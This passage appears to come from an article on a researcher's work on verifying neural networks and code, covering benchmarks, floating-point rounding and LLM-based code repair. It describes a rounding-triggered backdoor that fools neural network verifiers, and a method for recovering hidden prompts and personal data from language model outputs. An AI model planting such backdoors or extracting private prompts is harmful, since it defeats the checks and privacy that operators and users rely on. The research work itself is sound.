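Manino has also helped to develop ESBMC itself. In *Interval Analysis in Industrial-Scale BMC Software Verifiers* (2024), Menezes, Manino and colleagues measured how much it helps to work out each variable's range before calling the solver. In the corrected shop program, i must lie between 0 and 3 when the program reads the price, so the ranges alone prove that the read is safe. In tests on Intel's power management firmware and 9,537 competition programs, the technique was essential for solving 203 benchmarks, a gain equivalent to about 2% of the competition set. In *Verifying components of Arm(R) Confidential Computing Architecture with ESBMC* (2024), Tong Wu, Manino and three others applied the tool to firmware that keeps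 protected virtual machines separate from the rest of a computer. According to the survey *ESBMC* (2026), Arm jointly funds the Manchester centre that Cordeiro has directed since 2021, and gets access to ESBMC and a say in research priorities. Manino also co-wrote two competition papers in 2023, one on EBF, which combines bounded model checking with fuzzing (running a program on many generated inputs), and one on LF-checker, which uses machine learning to speed up the checking of concurrent programs. The latest ESBMC release under his name in the csauthors index, which is incomplete, is version 7.4 (2024).

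### Testing language models without an answer key

Language models are at least as hard to specify as image classifiers. Metamorphic testing avoids some of this difficulty by checking whether a model's answers to related inputs are consistent, so the tester doesn't need to know the right answers. Most earlier tests of this kind changed a single input slightly, for example by adding a typo, and checked that the answer stayed the same.

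In *Systematicity, Compositionality and Transitivity of Deep NLP Models* (2022), Manino, Rozanova and colleagues compared pairs and triples of inputs instead. If a model rates one film review as more positive than another, it should still do so after the tester adds "Thank you." to the start of both. They call this property systematicity. They tested it on a version of the language model RoBERTa trained to judge sentiment, using more than 112 million pairs drawn from 10,605 reviews. The order flipped in 4.5% to 10% of pairs, depending on the added sentence, and they considered the model fairly systematic. The test ignores how far apart two scores are, so some flips may be between reviews the model rated almost equally.

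A model can also be consistent and wrong. One model classified a review that called a film "this wretched work" as positive, but that review did not appear in any violation. The authors therefore recommend using metamorphic tests alongside ordinary ones.

They tested compositionality, meaning whether a model builds its answer from the parts of a sentence. "There was no fruit" implies "There was no apple", but "There was some fruit" does not imply "There was an apple". The answer depends on which word is more general and on whether the sentence reverses the direction of the inference, as "no" does. They took a RoBERTa model trained to judge such implications and trained a simple classifier on the signals in its second-to-last layer. The classifier identified with 98.8% accuracy whether one word was more general than the other. They then checked whether this internal signal ranked pairs of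 words in the same order as the model's final answers did.

The two orders conflicted in 40.6% of about 9 million comparisons, where random guessing would give 50%. The rate was 51.9% for sentences that reverse the inference and 31.2% for the others. The authors concluded that the model does not behave compositionally, but the test may be too strict. Fruit is more general than apple and tree is more general than pine, but there is no obvious reason why a model should rank these two pairs in the same order at both stages. Even a model that combined the parts correctly could order many such pairs at random.

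The worst results were for transitivity. If a model labels A a synonym of B and B a synonym of C, it should also label A a synonym of C. A multilingual model trained to recognise relations between words broke this rule in 80.9% of English cases and 61% of Chinese ones. Synonymy is not perfectly transitive, since "right" is a synonym of both "correct" and "entitlement", which are not synonyms of each other. This is a weaker excuse for failures on the relation between a general word and a more specific one, where the model still broke the rule in 72.3% of English cases.

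All these models are small and old by the standards of 2026, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. Other researchers have continued with the approach. In *Transitive self-consistency evaluation of NLI models without gold labels*, Wu and Last (2025) note that earlier studies of whether models judge implications transitively covered variations of only two of the four possible rules.

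Manino's own group followed up with a study of adjectives, *Montague semantics and modifier consistency measurement in neural language models*, which Carvalho, Manino and colleagues released in 2022 and published at the COLING conference in 2025. It draws on the logician Richard Montague's theory that the meaning of a phrase follows from the meanings of its parts by exact rules. A red car is both red and a car, but a fake gun is not a gun. The models' behaviour matched the theory only to a limited extent, and the researchers left open whether the models or the theory are at fault.

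## Language models, deployed code and the lectureship in AI security, 2024 to 2026

In his February 2025 seminar at the University of Manchester, Manino named four open problems that he thinks formal methods are the key to solving: consistent behaviour in language models, machine learning on encrypted data, model compression with a guaranteed limit on the error, and bug-free floating-point software.

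His condition, an unambiguous specification, is easier to meet for some problems than for others. For compression, CEG4N only had to show that two networks give the same label. Memory faults are even easier to specify, because nobody wants a program to read past the end of an array. Language is hard to specify, as with the adjectives, because verification is no use while people disagree about the right answer.

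### The languages for stating properties

Even when people agree on what a network should do, they may have trouble writing it down. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025), Manino and ten co-authors argued that researchers had concentrated on fast algorithms and neglected the languages in which users state the properties they want to verify.

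Much of their criticism concerned VNN-LIB, the standard format for these properties. Robustness can be written in one line of mathematics, but for images of fewer than 800 pixels the VNN-LIB file is a couple of thousand lines long. The format could refer to only one network at a time, so it could not directly express CEG4N's requirement that two networks agree. Neither VNN-LIB nor ONNX, the standard format for the networks themselves, had a formal definition.

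A second difficulty is the gap between the things an engineer cares about and the numbers a network receives, which they call the embedding gap. For example, the program encodes a "no" or "yes" input as 0 or 1. Restricting the verifier to those two values takes a lot of computation when there are many such inputs, so people usually let it consider everything in between. It may then report a counterexample at 0.97, which doesn't correspond to any real situation.

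The implementation gap is the difference between the network the verifier analyses and the program that runs. The ONNX format, for example, doesn't fix the order of additions, which affects rounding. The authors also wanted verifiers to produce proofs that a simpler program can check, and training methods to aim for exactly the property the verifier later tests. None of the eight tools they compared dealt with all five problems. ESBMC dealt with two, and α,β-CROWN, one of the strongest neural network verifiers, dealt with none.

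Their ideal remedy is a single language with dependent types, in which a type can include a condition such as "a list of 784 numbers between 0 and 1". The compiler rejects any program without a proof that it meets the condition. If the specification assumed real numbers, a program that used floating-point numbers would not compile. But every numerical library would need to be verified or replaced, and most engineers already use other tools. For the short term, they therefore proposed formally specifying what each existing tool accepts and guarantees. By their own comparison, this would leave the implementation gap open.

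Some of the criticisms of VNN-LIB are now out of date. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that version 2.0 has a formal grammar and can refer to several networks. Every benchmark in the competition's main track came with a version in the new format. Manino and three of his co-authors on the 2025 critique also co-wrote this report.

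### When a proof over real numbers fails

Mathematically, the activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), always rises as x rises. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) uses two nearby inputs to show that it can fall in 32-bit arithmetic.

At x = 15 the program computes 15/16 = 0.9375 exactly. At x = 15.00000286 the denominator should be 16.00000286, but 32-bit numbers just above 16 are about 0.0000019 apart, so the computer rounds it up to 16.00000381. The division then gives 0.93749994, which is lower than the result at x = 15, although the exact answer is about 0.93750001. So a proof over real numbers that SoftSign never falls as x increases is correct, but the program still breaks the property.

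A drop of 0.00000006 seldom matters by itself. However, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, showed that an attacker can use rounding to change a network's behaviour completely. Consider the sum

16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216

The researchers added a neuron to a classifier of handwritten digits. The neuron computes a sum that comes out as 1 in 64-bit arithmetic but 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, where the 1 is lost in rounding. They used its output to switch the network between normal and wrong answers. The network labelled 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit.

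The order of the additions can also act as a trigger, because subtracting before adding the 1 gives the right answer even in 32 bits. One such network, run in PyTorch on a graphics processor, scored 0.11% when processing one image at a time and 98.11% when processing ten at once.

A verifier is sound if everything it reports as proved is true. Szász and colleagues tested ten verifier set-ups, and none was sound for the deployed networks. All ten missed the backdoor that depended on precision and the hardest of the three that depended on the order of operations. The latter never activated in the eight environments they tried, although it could in principle. They also proved that, without information about the order of operations, a verifier's correct bound on the exact result can fail to contain the computed result.

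These networks are deliberate worst cases, and ordinary ones seem to be less sensitive. For their new benchmark, Manino and colleagues translated six competition networks into C. Verifiers that work with real numbers had found counterexamples to 208 properties of the six networks, and 206 of those properties also failed in the C programs. This test covers only properties that fail, so it doesn't show how many proofs of safety would still hold in C.

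Szász and colleagues expect that practical soundness will require strong assumptions about the environment, so that the verifier can follow the program's order of operations and rounding. Plain C code on a microcontroller comes close to allowing this, so Manino's approach is much better suited to small devices than to a graphics processor that may add the same numbers in a different order each time.

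The organisers of VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, have faced the same problem. Manino was one of eleven authors of the 2025 report, according to dblp, and one of nine in 2026. A tool gets 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one, so the organisers need to know which answers are wrong. Earlier rules accepted counterexamples that met the conditions only approximately, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as right.

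In 2026 the input had to meet the conditions exactly, and the organisers computed the output themselves in a fixed environment. If the output came within 0.0001 of a violation, the tool still got full points, but its counterexample didn't count against tools that had reported the property as proved. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, since the organisers' computation also involves rounding.

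### NeuroCodeBench 2.0

Software verifiers model rounding, but they did poorly on the first NeuroCodeBench. The second version has 912 properties, of which 450 hold and 462 fail. It ranges from single mathematical functions to networks with 170,000 parameters.

The new material includes single layers and networks that encode logic puzzles. The puzzles need inputs that are exactly 0 or 1, but a network accepts anything in between, so the benchmark requires that

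x − max(0, 2x − 1) = 0

The left side is 0.5 when x = 0.5 and 0.25 when x = 0.75. Of the numbers from 0 to 1, only 0 and 1 satisfy the equation. According to the paper, an earlier proof used a condition that every number between 0 and 1 satisfies.

The benchmark's answers are not completely certain. For 125 of the properties that hold, Manino and colleagues had to trust verifiers that reason over real numbers, although they warn against doing so in the paper.

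They ran the versions of eight verifiers submitted to the 2024 software verification competition, with 900 seconds of processor time and 15 GB of memory per property.

| Verifier | Correct | Wrong | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAchecker | 37 | 0 | 875 |
| Ultimate Automizer | 36 | 12 | 864 |
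| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 903 |

On average, a verifier was right on 11% of the properties, wrong on 3%, and reached no verdict on the rest. When the tools did reach a verdict, it was wrong 22% of the time. Most of the errors were false alarms, but PeSCo certified ten faulty programs as safe. Of the tools that made no errors, ESBMC solved the most properties. All five authors help to develop ESBMC, though they ran the competition version unchanged.

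Network size is still the main obstacle. The average verifier solved 42% of the properties of single layers but less than 10% in every category of whole networks. On the reinforcement learning networks, CBMC solved 80 of 296 properties and the other seven tools solved none. No tool solved any of the 35 properties of the networks that estimate probability densities. These networks have at most a few hundred neurons, whereas verifiers that ignore rounding can handle more than a million neurons for some properties.

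The C maths library was a likely cause of the wrong verdicts in 2023, so the authors tried giving the verifiers source code for functions such as the exponential. With one of the two libraries they tried, CBMC and Pinaka gave almost no wrong verdicts on the 180 properties that use such functions and kept nearly all their correct ones. The abstract understates this result by reporting "no visible improvements". CPAchecker and PeSCo reached more verdicts with the same library, but most of those were wrong.

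The first benchmark had already led developers to fix their tools. It exposed a fault in the way ESBMC carried out proofs by induction. On the new benchmark, the number of wrong verdicts fell from 295 with an earlier version of ESBMC to zero with the 2024 version. The 2025 version solved 231 properties but gave ten wrong verdicts. The 2026 version gave no wrong verdicts but solved only 114 properties, fewer than the 2024 version.

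Manino and his co-authors conclude that checking a whole network at this level is possible in principle but beyond current tools. To account for rounding, they plan to adapt the methods of real-number verifiers, such as splitting a problem into smaller cases and bounding each one with straight lines.

### Repairing memory faults with a language model

Verifiers do better when they only have to check that a network's code uses memory safely. Charalambous, Manino and Cordeiro (2024) tested whether a language model could repair the faults that ESBMC finds, in *Automated Repair of AI Code with Large Language Models and Formal Verification*. To get enough faulty code, they made small automatic changes to 505 programs from the first NeuroCodeBench, such as replacing < with <=, the mistake in the shop program. This produced 81,129 variants, some of which were still safe.

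The repair loop has four steps:

1. ESBMC checks a program for memory faults.
2. If it finds one, GPT-3.5-Turbo receives the faulty line and ESBMC's report, and proposes a new line.
3. The new line goes into the program, and ESBMC checks it again.
4. If the program still fails, the model gets another attempt, with a record of the earlier ones.

The authors first compared 144 prompts on 100 programs each, with one attempt per program. The best prompt repaired about 18% of the programs. Allowing retries raised this to about 25%, with little gain after the third attempt. When shown more of the surrounding code, the model tended to leave out large parts of what it had been shown, and the best such prompt repaired only 4%. Telling the model that it was a dog worked about as well as telling it that it was an automated repair tool.

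In the authors' figures for single-line prompts, the model made more successful repairs when it was given ESBMC's report, although they write that the report made it perform worse. The share of patches that passed the final check rose from 5.3% without the report to 7.1% when it came after the code and 9.6% when it came before. The authors may have been referring to the share of patches that compiled, which fell from 55% to just over 40% with the report.

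A repair counted as successful if the program compiled and ESBMC found no memory fault. The researchers had removed the checks on the network's output, so a repair could pass even if it changed what the network computes.

These success rates are weak evidence of how well repair works in 2026, because GPT-3.5-Turbo is several generations old. It could process only 16,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, which was one reason the authors showed it a single line. The loop works with other models, so developers can substitute a better one, but the verifier's limits would remain. When the authors built the dataset, they gave ESBMC five minutes per program, and it left a fairly large share undecided.

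### Hiding inputs and recovering them

A hospital may want to use a company's neural network without revealing its patients' data. Homomorphic encryption lets the company compute on encrypted numbers and return an answer that only the hospital can read. Many such schemes can only add and multiply, so programmers replace activation functions with polynomials. For example, x²/2 + x/2 + 0.0625 stays within 0.0625 of the common activation function max(0, x) for every x between −1 and 1. At x = 2, however, it gives 3.06 instead of 2. To guarantee the accuracy of the final answer, programmers must prove that no neuron's input leaves the range and bound how the errors accumulate.

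Manino has co-written two papers on guarantees of this kind, according to dblp. *Certified Private Inference on Neural Networks via Lipschitz-Guided Abstraction Refinement* appeared in 2023, written with Bernardo Magri, Mustafa Mustafa and Cordeiro. A Lipschitz constant limits how much a network's output can change for a given change in its input, so it can help bound the effect of an error. *Certified Error Analysis of Homomorphically Encrypted Neural Networks* followed in 2025, written with Philipp Kern and Carsten Sinz.

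Manino has also studied how to find the prompt behind a language model's output, even when someone else might prefer to keep that prompt private. He worked with Youcheng Sun, Cordeiro and Adrians Skapars, a postgraduate at Manchester. One motive was the risk of slander, where someone publishes an offensive text and falsely says that a company's model wrote it. Their first attempt, *Was it Slander?* (2024), used 30 short conversations with GPT-2 and Llama 2. The search methods they tried, including genetic algorithms, were not effective at recovering exact prompts.

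Skapars, Manino and colleagues introduced a better method, SODA, in *GPT, But Backwards* (2025). A prompt of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257 has about 10⁴⁷ possibilities, far too many to try. SODA instead starts with an equal mixture of all tokens at each position, runs the mixture through the model, and adjusts the proportions to bring the model's output closer to the observed one. After each adjustment, it picks the token with the largest proportion at each position and tests whether those tokens reproduce the output. If the search gets stuck, it restarts from random proportions.

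On a model with 33 million parameters, SODA exactly recovered 79.5% of random prompts of up to ten tokens, about four times as many as the next-best method. It recovered 98.5% of five-token prompts but only 13.6% of ten-token prompts. On a model with 3 billion parameters, it recovered 42.4% of five-token prompts and no ten-token prompts. The team also recovered some natural sentences of up to 17 tokens, and 139 tokens of personal information from synthetic conversations.

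SODA needs access to the model's internals, and it works far better with the probabilities the model gave to possible next tokens than with the text alone. For prompts of up to three tokens and outputs of 100 tokens, it recovered 94.1% of prompts with all the probabilities and 16.7% without any. Ordinary users usually write longer prompts, so SODA is not much of a threat to them. It is also of limited use against slander, because although a matching prompt is good evidence that the model wrote a text, a failed search clears the company only if the prompt would have been short enough for SODA to find almost every time.

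### Funding and public views

ARIA, the British government's agency for high-risk research, supports Manino's work on deployed code. Its *Mathematics for Safe AI* page lists an active project called "Hardware-Level AI Safety Verification", which he shares with Mirco Giacobbe of the University of Birmingham. The project has one of 15 small grants of up to £500,000 each, and this funding is acknowledged in the floating-point paper. Manino is accepting PhD students, according to his University of Manchester profile.

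ARIA bases the programme on the belief that future AI could greatly improve or threaten civilisation, and that testing alone will not be reliable enough to certify it. Accepting the grant doesn't show that Manino shares this belief. He gives no view in his seminar abstract or university profile on the wider risks of AI or on how governments should regulate it.
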